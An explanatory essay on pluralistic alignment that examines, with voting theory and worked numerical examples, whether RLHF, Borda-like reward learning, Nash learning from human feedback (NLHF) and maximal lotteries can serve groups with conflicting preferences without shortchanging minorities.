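# Can one AI model serve groups with conflicting preferences without sacrificing any of them?

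## The problem and the concepts needed to state it

A language model serves many people, and on some prompts they want incompatible answers. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and 70% of users prefer A while 30% prefer B. A model that gives everyone the same answer disappoints 30% of its users if it gives A and 70% if it gives B. Researchers call the study of what a model could do instead pluralistic alignment, where alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend.

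*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models that preceded ChatGPT, states that nobody can train a system aligned to everyone's preferences at once. It suggests models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) grant that serving conflicting groups with one model "may seem impossible" but argue that it can be done. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they use different ideas of what it takes to serve a group and what counts as answering a prompt.

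Training a separate model for each user would avoid the problem, but Cai and Zheng reject this because it would take too much computing and labour. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives two further reasons for using a single model. The developer may not know what type of user sent a prompt, and a widely accepted standard may matter more than individual taste on questions of truth or safety. "Type" here refers to a user's preferences, and a "group" is a set of users who rank the possible answers to a prompt in the same or nearly the same way. A group need not match any demographic category, because people of similar background still disagree, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*.

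### Policies and RLHF

A language model generates text by repeated random draws, so the same prompt can yield different answers. The model's policy, written π(y|x), is the probability of giving answer y to prompt x. In the 70/30 example, one number, π(A|x), describes the whole policy. The model always answers A if this number is 1, always answers B if it is 0, and answers A seven times in ten on average if it is 0.7.

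Developers adjust the policy after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus. A standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. The developer first trains a model to follow instructions, then collects people's preferences and fits a reward model to them, and finally changes the policy so that its answers score highly on the reward model. At this stage, developers now also train models on tasks whose answers a program can check, where the question of whose preferences count hardly arises.

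The preferences come as comparisons between answers. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI had a team of about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Each pair within a ranking counted as one comparison, so a ranking of nine answers gave 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so the data seldom showed where people disagreed.

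The reward model turns such comparisons into a number r(x,y) for each answer y to a prompt x. It normally rests on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. For answers A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 0% or 100% as the difference between the rewards grows. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. The developer fits the model by choosing the rewards that make the observed comparisons most probable. In the 70/30 example, with enough comparisons from a representative sample of users, the fit gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

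That figure fits a population where 70% of people always prefer A and 30% always prefer B, but it fits equally well a population where everyone picks A seven times in ten. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that standard methods treat annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared judgment. This amounts to assuming the second population, which is the wrong assumption for a developer worried about the 30%.

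In the last step of RLHF the developer searches for the policy that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. The developer sets β, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to π₀. Lowering β allows the policy to change more to increase reward, but raises the risk that it exploits errors in the reward model.

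If training reaches the exact optimum, the new probability of each answer is proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). Halpern and colleagues write this formula with β inverted. If the starting model answers A and B equally often, the trained model answers A 70% of the time with β = 1, 84% with β = 0.5, and 99.98% with β = 0.1. The users' preferences are the same in all three cases, so only the strength of the penalty changes how often the 30% see the answer they want.

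### Win rates, majorities and cycles

Researchers usually compare two policies by win rate, the probability that a randomly drawn user prefers the first policy's output to the second's. If 70% of users prefer answer A to answer B, always answering A has a win rate of 70% against always answering B. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the largest InstructGPT model had a win rate of 85% against GPT-3, the model OpenAI built it from. That figure doesn't show whether the other 15% of judgments came from everyone occasionally preferring GPT-3 or from a few people preferring it nearly every time. It also doesn't measure strength of preference, so a mild preference counts as much as a strong one.

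Two policies can give the same answer, so a win rate is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted. For example, a policy that answers A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 might be compared with one that always answers A. The two give the same answer in 70% of comparisons. If 30% of users prefer B, the first policy wins another 9% (0.3 × 0.3) by giving B to a user who prefers it. Its win rate is 44% if a tie counts as half a win. Cai and Zheng count a tie between identical answers as a full win for the policy under test, which makes the win rate 79%.

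Voting theory supplies the remaining vocabulary. A Condorcet winner is an answer that a majority prefers to each other answer, taken one at a time. In the 70/30 example A is the Condorcet winner. With three or more answers there may be none. Imagine three groups of equal size with these rankings:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
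| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each of these majorities contains two-thirds of the users, and together their preferences form what voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. Whichever answer a model gives to everyone, there is another that two-thirds of its users prefer.

A reward model also can't represent a cycle. To match the three majorities, r(A) would have to exceed r(B), r(B) would have to exceed r(C), and r(C) would have to exceed r(A), which is impossible for any three numbers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) traces the classical impossibility for reward learning to this problem. Each group's preferences are consistent, and the cycle appears only when a developer pools them.

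### What "not sacrificing a group" can mean

The most demanding reading is that every group gets its favourite answer. No single answer to the 70/30 prompt can be the favourite of both groups. Cai and Zheng's concept of universal alignment, a state in which the system suits every possible user, is close to this reading.

On a weaker reading, training must only leave no group worse off than it was under the starting model. Researchers use different baselines for this comparison. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure each person's welfare against a model that picks between two options at random. They consider floors on that welfare for individuals or for groups. A floor of zero means that nobody does worse than under random choice. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026),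 the developer instead maximises the primary users' reward while keeping a protected group's expected reward above a required minimum. The developer must then identify the group and justify the minimum.

The starting model determines how much this weaker standard permits. If it answers A half the time and B half the time, any change helps one group and harms the other, so a single-answer policy that harms neither must keep the same split. If it instead answers A 40% of the time, B 40% of the time, and gives a useless answer the remaining 20%, training can move it to 55% A and 45% B. Both groups then get their favourite more often, and neither gets the useless answer.

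"Not sacrificing" can also mean giving each group a fair chance of getting its favourite answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues examine random dictatorship, a voting rule that draws one person at random and adopts that person's preferred answer. When everyone has the same chance of being drawn, the rule selects A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Someone who thinks that groups rather than individuals deserve equal chances would want 50% for each. Either way, a user who prefers B will often receive A, and the fairness of the draw may not satisfy them.

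These standards can conflict. Random dictatorship gives the smaller group a chance of getting its preferred answer, B, in proportion to the group's size. But if the starting model answered A and B equally often, the rule cuts that chance from 50% to 30%, so it fails the test of leaving nobody worse off.

### Ways a model can respond

The impossibility claims apply to a model that gives one fixed answer, or to a single reward that favors one such answer. Researchers have proposed several ways around these claims, all of which change what the model is allowed to produce.

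| Way of responding | In the 70/30 example, the model | A user who prefers B receives |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed answer | gives A every time | A |
| One random answer | draws A or B, for instance with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 | B with probability 0.3 |
| Several answers to choose from | shows A and B together | B, by choosing it |
| One answer that sets out several views | presents both A and B in one text | B alongside A |
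| An answer that depends on who asks | gives A to one group and B to the other | B, if the system has placed the user correctly |

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) named three kinds of pluralistic model, and much of the later literature uses their terms. A model is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. It is Overton pluralistic if it presents every reasonable answer. The name refers to the "Overton window", the range of ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time. A model is steerably pluralistic if it faithfully follows a perspective that someone specifies.

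Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. They imagine a population in which 50% want broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access. An Overton answer covers all three positions. A distributional model supports keeping current access one time in five. A steerable model told to put people with limited mobility first bases its answer on that priority.

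Sorensen and colleagues see drawbacks in each of these approaches. A model that matches a population's opinions will repeat the harmful ones in proportion to how common they are, and somebody has to decide which population to match. An Overton answer needs space and a judgment about which views are reasonable. If that judgment is poor, the answer can make a weak position look equal to a strong one. Steering requires deciding which perspectives to allow, and broad group labels can lead to stereotypes.

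In Cai and Zheng's approach, the model produces a menu of k answers and the user picks one. In a sampled menu, the k answers are independent draws from one policy, so the same answer can appear twice. A fixed menu, which voting theorists call a committee, is a set of k answers chosen deliberately and shown to everyone. Menus overlap with the Overton idea, since Sorensen and colleagues apply their definition to sets of answers as well as to a single text that combines them. But a user who picks from a menu gets one complete answer and doesn't have to work out what to do with a survey of views. Cai and Zheng add that a provider could let a small auxiliary model choose from the menu for the user, based on the user's past interactions, so that the answer depends on who asks.

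Answers of that kind would settle the 70/30 example if the system always knew which group a user belonged to. Often it has to guess, and bad guesses can go unnoticed in overall figures. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still chooses A half the time overall, the same rate as the combined population.

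## Proofs that a single reward or a single answer favours some groups

No single answer can please both groups in the 70/30 example, and we don't need a theorem to show this. Theorems are useful when there are three or more answers, when a developer has to learn what people want from comparisons, and when we want to know how much a group loses.

### Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

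Discussions of conflicting preferences often turn to two results from voting theory. Kenneth Arrow published the older one in 1951. It concerns rules that combine people's rankings into one overall ranking. Suppose there are at least three answers and a finite number of people, and the rule must return a complete ranking without cycles for every possible combination of individual rankings. Arrow considered two conditions:

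- **Unanimity:** if everyone ranks x above y, so does the overall ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** whether x ranks above y overall depends only on how each person ranks x against y, wherever they place the other answers.

Arrow proved that any rule meeting both conditions is a dictatorship, meaning that the overall ranking always follows the same person's strict preferences, whatever everyone else prefers.

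Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the other theorem in the 1970s. It applies to rules that pick a single winner without using chance, work for every combination of strict rankings, and have at least three answers that can each win under some combination. If nobody can ever get an answer they like better by misreporting their ranking, such a rule is again a dictatorship, meaning it always picks one particular person's favourite among the answers that can win.

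Both theorems describe how a rule behaves across all possible populations, so they don't show how well one policy serves one population, or that a single model must fail a group. If everyone has the same favourite answer, a model can give it to all of them, even though both theorems still hold. With only two answers, as in the 70/30 example, majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions and gives nobody a reason to lie, yet 30% of users don't get the answer they want. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is also about honesty, which matters to a developer whose annotators might exaggerate to influence the model, but it doesn't measure anyone's loss.

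### Reward learning ranks answers by Borda score

Halpern and colleagues show that, in an idealised case, the Bradley–Terry model used in reward learning ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. They assume that the developer knows how often people prefer each answer to every other answer, and can assign each answer whatever reward fits best.

The Borda score of an answer y is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random answer y′ from the pool used for comparisons:

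Borda(y) = average over y′ of P(y preferred to y′).

An answer compared with itself counts as one half. The proof takes three steps:

1. At the best fit, a tiny change in r(y) can't improve the fit. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the model's predicted win rate for y, averaged over the pool, must equal the actual one: average over y′ of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))) = Borda(y).
2. The left-hand side rises whenever r(y) rises, and it is the same function of the reward for every answer, because the pool is the same.
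3. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

This rule can overturn a clear majority. Suppose that users rank three answers as follows, and that the comparisons draw on all three equally often:

| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A | M | B |
| 40% | M | B | A |

A is the first choice of 60% of users, so it beats each alternative head to head and is the Condorcet winner. But its Borda score is 57%, against 63% for M and 30% for B. M scores highest because everyone prefers it to B. The fitted reward for M is about 0.31 higher than the reward for A, which implies that 58% of users prefer M to A, when only 40% do. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often and β = 0.1, the trained model answers M about 95% of the time.

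A single reward can thus favour a minority. Here the 40% get their first choice, while the 60% get their second. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower group. They also report the classic criticism that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

The result depends on B, an answer that is nobody's favourite. M gets a higher reward than A only when B makes up more than a fifth of the pool of answers sampled for comparison, so removing B puts A ahead. Reward learning avoids Arrow's dictatorship by giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on what else is in the pool, and whoever assembles the pool influences which group wins. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with two equally large groups, where raising one answer's share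 of the pool from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. The example already assumes unlimited data, so collecting more wouldn't help. The same paper analyses a Pew survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda rule ranked first an option that was only the second or third preference of each political group, and a modest change to the pool put a different option first.

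Near-copies of an answer have a similar effect, since each copy counts as a separate opponent. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but someone must decide when two answers count as similar. They also note that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. Answers are then ranked by how many of these votes they win, which would put A first in the example above, so a routine choice in data processing can decide which group gets its favourite.

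The Borda rule also fails to maximise average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example in which three equally large groups judge summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Reward learning ranks the medium summary first, although the long and short ones each have a higher average reward. The fitted reward does not capture how strongly the first two groups feel. No majority is overruled, since the medium summary also wins each pairwise vote with 50.3%.

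### How far a shared model falls short for each group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much a group loses under RLHF. They score a policy for each group by taking the average reward that the group's own reward function assigns to it and subtracting the KL penalty. A group's alignment gap is the score of the best policy for that group alone minus the score of the policy that RLHF produces from everyone's comparisons.

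Their impossibility theorem puts a lower bound on this gap:

gap ≥ C · ε · (1 − η).

Here η is the group's share of the population giving feedback, so the bound is larger for small groups. The distinctiveness ε is how much this group's preferences differ from those of some reference group, minus the largest such difference for any other group. The constant C depends on the strength of the penalty, the features that the reward model uses to describe answers, and the smallest probability that the policy gives to any answer.

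The last step of the proof should square ε(1 − η) but doesn't. With ε = 0.5 and η = 0.3, the factor in the theorem should be 0.12, not 0.35. The corrected bound is weaker, but it still grows with distinctiveness and shrinks with the group's share.

The theorem also assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features, and that every answer keeps some minimum probability. Its proof assumes that a single Bradley–Terry model can exactly reproduce the pooled preferences of several Bradley–Terry groups, which *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves is false in general. Finally, one group must stand out. If three groups all differ from one another by the same amount, ε is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee a gap for any of them, even though one shared policy can't be ideal for all three.

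A positive gap doesn't mean that training harmed the group, because the comparison is with a model built for that group alone. The 70/30 example shows the difference. Suppose each user's reward is 1 for the preferred answer and 0 for the other, users choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the starting model gives A and B equally often, and β = 1. Training on everyone's comparisons then produces a model that answers A 59% of the time. The groups' scores are:

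| Group | Starting model | Model trained on everyone | Model trained for this group alone | Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% who prefer A | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 30% who prefer B | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.23 |

Both groups have a gap, yet training made the larger group better off and the smaller one worse off. The theorem implies a gap for both because, with two groups, ε is the same for each. If the starting model also gave a useless answer a fifth of the time, training could raise both scores and still leave both groups with a gap. The theorem therefore shows that a shared model serves groups less well than separate models would. It doesn't show whether a group ends up worse off than with the starting model. Chakraborty and colleagues use the result to motivate a training method that raises the score of whichever group is worst off.

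### How often majorities form a cycle

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, say that a reward model captures a population's preferences if, for every pair of answers, it gives the higher reward to the one a majority prefers. This requires less than satisfying each group, and the rewards need not follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Assuming no ties, they prove that such a reward model exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle.

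One direction is clear from the three-group cycle of A, B and C, since no three numbers can match it. For the other direction, if there is no cycle, the answers can be ranked so that each one beats all those below it, and any decreasing numbers will work as rewards. Even when a suitable reward model exists, training may not find it. In the example with A, M and B, the majorities form no cycle, but the Bradley–Terry fit still puts M above A.

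Liu and colleagues then ask how common cycles are. With three answers, there are six possible rankings, and a simulation found that about 6% of the ways of dividing a population among them produce a cycle. For larger numbers of answers they use the Luce model. Each answer has a positive weight, and each annotator builds a ranking by drawing answers one at a time without replacement, with probability proportional to weight. An answer with a large weight tends to rank high. If all the weights lie between two fixed positive bounds and at least three annotators rank n answers, the probability of a cycle somewhere among them is at least

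1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂ n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability therefore approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. A language model can produce an enormous number of answers to a prompt, so Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will almost certainly fail to represent human preferences.

That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, for three reasons. First, the constants depend on the number of annotators. Under the Luce model, the answer with the larger weight wins a pairwise comparison more than half the time. So if the set of answers is fixed and their weights differ, a large enough group of annotators will almost always produce majorities that follow the weights, with no cycle. Second, a single cycle among three poor answers satisfies the theorem but would hardly affect what a trained model says. Third, all annotators draw their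 rankings from the same distribution, which describes random variation around a common tendency better than groups with opposing values.

Capturing majority preferences is also a different goal from serving every group. In the 70/30 example there is no cycle, and a reward model captures the majority preference perfectly by giving A the higher reward, but this does not benefit the 30%.

### A reward model can reject an answer that everyone prefers

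The Borda result assumes that each answer can have its own reward. A real reward model must score answers it has never seen, so it computes rewards from features of the text, and changing one answer's reward changes others too. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, a linear reward model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. It proves that fitting such a model can violate unanimity, meaning that one answer gets a lower reward than another even though everyone prefers it. This can happen even if the developer knows everyone's complete ranking. The theorem covers Bradley–Terry fitting and a wide range of similar methods.

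Their example uses two groups and six answers, each described by two features. The larger group likes both features, while the smaller group dislikes the first and ignores the second. Three of the answers have feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the groups rank them in opposite orders. The best fit to these comparisons gives the first feature a positive weight and the second a weight of zero.

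Each of the other three answers is a near-copy of one of these. The copy of (0, 0) has slightly less of the first feature and somewhat more of the second. The larger group prefers the copy because the gain in the second feature outweighs the loss in the first, and the smaller group prefers it because they dislike the first feature. But the reward model's score depends almost entirely on the first feature, so it ranks the copy below the original. Adding the copies hardly changes the weights because they are so close to the originals.

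Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to limits on the size of the reward's weights. Where people disagree, large differences in reward make the fit worse, which keeps the weights small. Frequent comparisons and those with large differences in features mainly determine these weights, so a unanimous preference between two very similar answers has little influence.

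More flexible reward models don't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. Their counterexample for polynomials of degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 answers, so a more flexible model needs a larger set of answers before it fails in this way. They also show that linear rewards respect unanimity under idealised conditions, where the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and all involve differences of equal size. Developers might therefore reduce the problem by choosing comparisons carefully.

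Other researchers would change the procedure. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the answers that a linear reward could place there and chooses the one that beats the most other answers by majority vote. It never reverses a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for linear rewards that produced fewer axiom violations than Bradley–Terry fitting on synthetic and real preference data.

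These proofs show that failures exist but not how common they are, and perfect unanimity is rare in a large population. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because a few principles will often agree. Unlike the other problems, this failure benefits no group, because everyone would prefer the answer that the model ranked lower.

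### What one comparison per person cannot reveal

Some of the loss comes from the data because, as the 70/30 example showed, one comparison per person can't distinguish random choices from firm, opposing preferences. The difference matters most when half choose A and half choose B. If nobody cares, either answer will do, but if each half strongly wants its own answer, giving everyone the same answer seriously disappoints half the users.

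Asking different people about different pairs of answers can fail to reveal that groups disagree. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) gives a short proof for linear rewards. Suppose half the population has some set of feature weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights. If one half chooses an answer with probability p, the other half chooses it with probability 1 − p, so the average is 50%. This holds for every pair, however intense the preferences are, so even infinitely many such comparisons can't distinguish this population from one in which everyone is indifferent.

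Asking each person a second question shows whether people are indifferent or belong to opposing camps. If they are indifferent and choose at random, their first answer doesn't help predict their second. But in opposing camps, someone who chose the shorter of two summaries will probably choose the shorter one again. The totals for each question are 50% either way, so the split shows up only when each person's answers are paired.

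Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, turned this idea into a theorem. One comparison per person is enough to find the population's average preference but can't reveal how widely people differ from that average. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the entire distribution of preferences. The theorem requires that:

- each person's preferences are a linear function of known features;
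- everyone's feature weights have the same overall size;
- the distribution is smooth, so that no positive share of people has exactly the same weights;
- the developer can question as many randomly drawn people as needed;
- the developer can find a pair of answers that differ in any chosen combination of features.

The last condition is hard to meet because nobody knows how to write two answers that differ only in a specified way. The requirement of equal size also matters, because *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that if some groups can feel more strongly than others, even the average reward can't be learned from anonymous comparisons.

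A more informative question can replace the second comparison. Ge and colleagues show that one comparison per person is enough if people respond only when their preference is strong. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier econometrics result to show that asking each person to choose among three answers is also enough. Their proof requires that choices follow a generalisation of the Bradley–Terry model, the features vary sufficiently, extreme preferences are not too common, and the answers shown don't depend on the person's preferences. They tested this on three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. With two options per question, the models trained for the opposite pair predicted their choices correctly 52% and 55% of the time, barely better than chance. With three options, both figures rose to 58%, but accuracy for the third personality fell from 65% to 63%.

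The missing information about how preferences are spread affects which answer a developer should choose. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, so a developer who cares about inequality would prefer the first but can't identify it without knowing how preferences are spread. Many annotators already make more than one comparison, but Ge and colleagues note that datasets typically drop the identifiers that would link them. Keeping anonymous identifiers would preserve much of this information with little extra effort.

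### The assumptions behind the proofs

Most of these proofs reduce a population's preferences to one ranking of the answers, or to one number for each answer. All of them concern a single ranking, reward or policy that applies to every user, even when users' preferences differ. None allows a user who dislikes an answer to choose another. Each proposed way around the proofs gives up at least one of these features.

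A model that answers at random doesn't have to treat one answer as the winner, and NLHF can train such a model from pairwise preferences without fitting a reward. But randomness alone doesn't remove the alignment gap. In the 70/30 example, the model trained on everyone already answers at random, and a user who prefers B still gets A 59% of the time. Menus drop the assumption that each user receives only one answer, and personalisation drops the assumption that everyone faces the same policy.

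A developer can learn how preferences are spread by asking people more questions, but this doesn't resolve conflicts between those preferences. A developer who learns that 70% of users strongly want A and 30% strongly want B must still decide what the model will show those users.

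## Proofs about giving one answer at random

If a model draws its answer at random, someone still has to choose the probabilities. Voting theorists call a probability distribution over answers a lottery. They have studied several, which differ in how much probability they give to the answer a minority prefers. Alignment researchers have studied the maximal lottery most, and in the 70/30 example it gives the minority's preferred answer zero probability.

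### The maximal lottery

Imagine a game in which two players each pick an answer without seeing the other's choice. A randomly drawn user then says which answer they prefer, and the losing player pays the winner one point. If both players picked the same answer, nobody pays. On average, a player who picks y against y′ gains

M(y, y′) = P(y preferred to y′) − P(y′ preferred to y),

which voting theorists call the margin of y over y′.

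Players may also pick at random. Because the rules treat both players alike and one player's gain is the other's loss, each has a strategy that doesn't lose on average against any opponent. Such a strategy, called a maximal lottery, has a win rate of at least 50% against every other policy, counting a tie as half a win. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed its theory in 1984.

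The three-group Condorcet cycle shows how to find one. There A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two-thirds to one-third, so every winning margin is 1/3. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that the lottery gives A, B and C. Against an opponent who always picks A, the lottery gains 1/3 when it gives C and loses 1/3 when it gives B. It must not lose on average to any of the three fixed answers:

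- against always A: (c − b)/3 ≥ 0;
- against always B: (a − c)/3 ≥ 0;
- against always C: (b − a)/3 ≥ 0.

So c is at least b, a is at least c, and b is at least a. All three must therefore be equal, so the lottery gives each answer one third of the time. The lottery ties with always answering A when it gives A, wins a third of the time when it gives B, and wins two-thirds of the time when it gives C. Counting a tie as half a win, the average of 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3 is 1/2, and the same holds against always answering B or C.

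Equal groups make the maximal lottery look fairer than it is. Suppose A is the favourite of 45% of users, B of 35% and C of 20%, with the same rankings as before. The majorities still form a cycle, but the margins are now 0.3 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C, and 0.1 for C over A. In a three-answer cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the maximal lottery gives A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%. B appears a third as often as C, although more users have B as their favourite.

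### Which voting axioms it meets

Maximal lotteries avoid several faults of reward learning. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always gives it. In the earlier example, a fitted reward put M above A because of how often B appeared in the comparisons. The maximal lottery always gives A, however often B appears.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists two further properties, citing 2016 work by Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig. Adding an exact copy of an answer only divides that answer's probability among the copies. If one lottery is maximal for each of two populations, it is also maximal for the two combined. No rule that always picks a single winner has both properties. In 2020, Brandl and Brandt showed that if people prefer whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give them the better answer, the conditions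 of Arrow's theorem can hold without a dictator, and the rule that satisfies them selects maximal lotteries.

The rule also has weaknesses. Halpern and colleagues note that adding an answer almost identical to an existing one can change the lottery, and language models produce many such near-copies. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that maximal lotteries also fail monotonicity, the condition that moving an answer up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability. In the cycle, if some users who ranked A just below B move it just above, the margin of A over B grows. That margin determines the weight of C, so C becomes more likely and A less likely.

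### Training a model toward the maximal lottery

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, applies this game to language models. The developer trains a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a cycle. The developer then looks for the policy π with the best win rate against its strongest opponent π′:

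max over π, min over π′, of P(π preferred to π′).

For a single prompt with a finite set of answers and no KL penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery. Nobody can list every answer a language model might give, so developers approximate the solution through self-play. The model generates answers, the preference model compares them with other answers from the same model or an earlier version, and training makes the winners more likely. Gokul Swamy and colleagues developed one such method in 2024.

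*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proved that the training objective leads to a maximal lottery if indifference between two answers counts as half a preference for each. Ordinary comparison data meet this condition when indifferent annotators choose at random. Some people often pick whichever answer they see first, so the developer should also shuffle the order of the answers.

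They tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, by asking it to choose red, green or blue as its favourite colour. The training data were 2,048 simulated comparisons from a population whose preferences formed a cycle. With Swamy and colleagues' method, the model gave each colour about 33% of the time. With RLHF, it gave the same arbitrary colour every time.

### Why the 30% get nothing

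With only two answers there can be no cycle. In the 70/30 example the margin of A over B is 0.4. A policy that gives B with probability b has a win rate of

0.5 − 0.2b

against always A, if a tie counts as half a win. Any chance of B lowers this below 50%, so the maximal lottery always gives A. Drawing several answers from it would not help the minority either, because every draw would be A.

Kim and colleagues show that both NLHF and RLHF without a KL penalty always give the larger group's answer, even when the two groups are almost equal in size. If a few people change their minds and the majority flips, the policy switches from always giving one group's answer to always giving the other's.

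In practice, developers add a KL penalty to the game, which keeps some of the starting model's variety. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, NLHF with a penalty of strength β produces a model that gives A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.2/β)). That is 55% for β = 1, 88% for β = 0.1 and 98% for β = 0.05. Minority users get B some of the time only because the penalty keeps the model close to where it started. If the starting model rarely gave B, they would rarely get it even with the penalty.

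The result also depends on how ties count. Cai and Zheng count a tie as a full win for the policy under test. Under this rule, always giving A has a win rate of only 70% against always giving B. A policy that gives A with probability 0.7 does better in the worst case, with a win rate of 79% against both always A and always B. With two answers, the proportional policy is always the best one under this rule. The users' preferences haven't changed, but giving both answers now helps because a policy gets full credit for matching its opponent's answer.

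### When NLHF gives more than one answer

Liu and colleagues proved that, if no pair of answers is exactly tied, NLHF without a KL penalty gives a single answer when there is a Condorcet winner and otherwise mixes at least three. It can't mix just two, because a majority would prefer one of them to the other, and always giving that one would beat the mixture.

A cycle doesn't always produce a mixture. If A, B and C form a cycle but a fourth answer beats all three, NLHF always gives the fourth. NLHF only ever gives answers from the smallest set whose members each beat every answer outside it, and it may leave out some of its members.

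A mixture can leave out a minority completely, although Liu and colleagues describe mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. Suppose A has three versions, and the 70% prefer every version to B while the 30% prefer B to every version. Suppose also that everyone's preferences among the three versions form the familiar cycle with equal groups. NLHF then gives each version of A a third of the time and never gives B, so the minority is no better off than when A had only one version.

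Liu and colleagues also study how often a Condorcet winner exists, again using the Luce model, in which all annotators rank the answers at random according to the same weights. If the number of annotators is fixed and the number of answers n grows, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls to zero, roughly as 1/√n with three annotators and nearly as fast as 1/n with a large odd number of annotators. They conclude that NLHF is likely to give varied answers.

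Like the result on cycles, this one depends on having few annotators relative to the number of answers. Suppose one answer has twice the weight of every other. A random annotator then prefers it to any given rival with probability 2/3. With 500 annotators, the chance that it fails to win a majority against a given rival is below one in a trillion, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value. Even with a million rivals, it is a Condorcet winner with probability above 99.9999%. A widely used model serves far more than 500 people, so if the aim is to serve its users rather than a handful of annotators, the theorem gives little indication of how often NLHF will mix.

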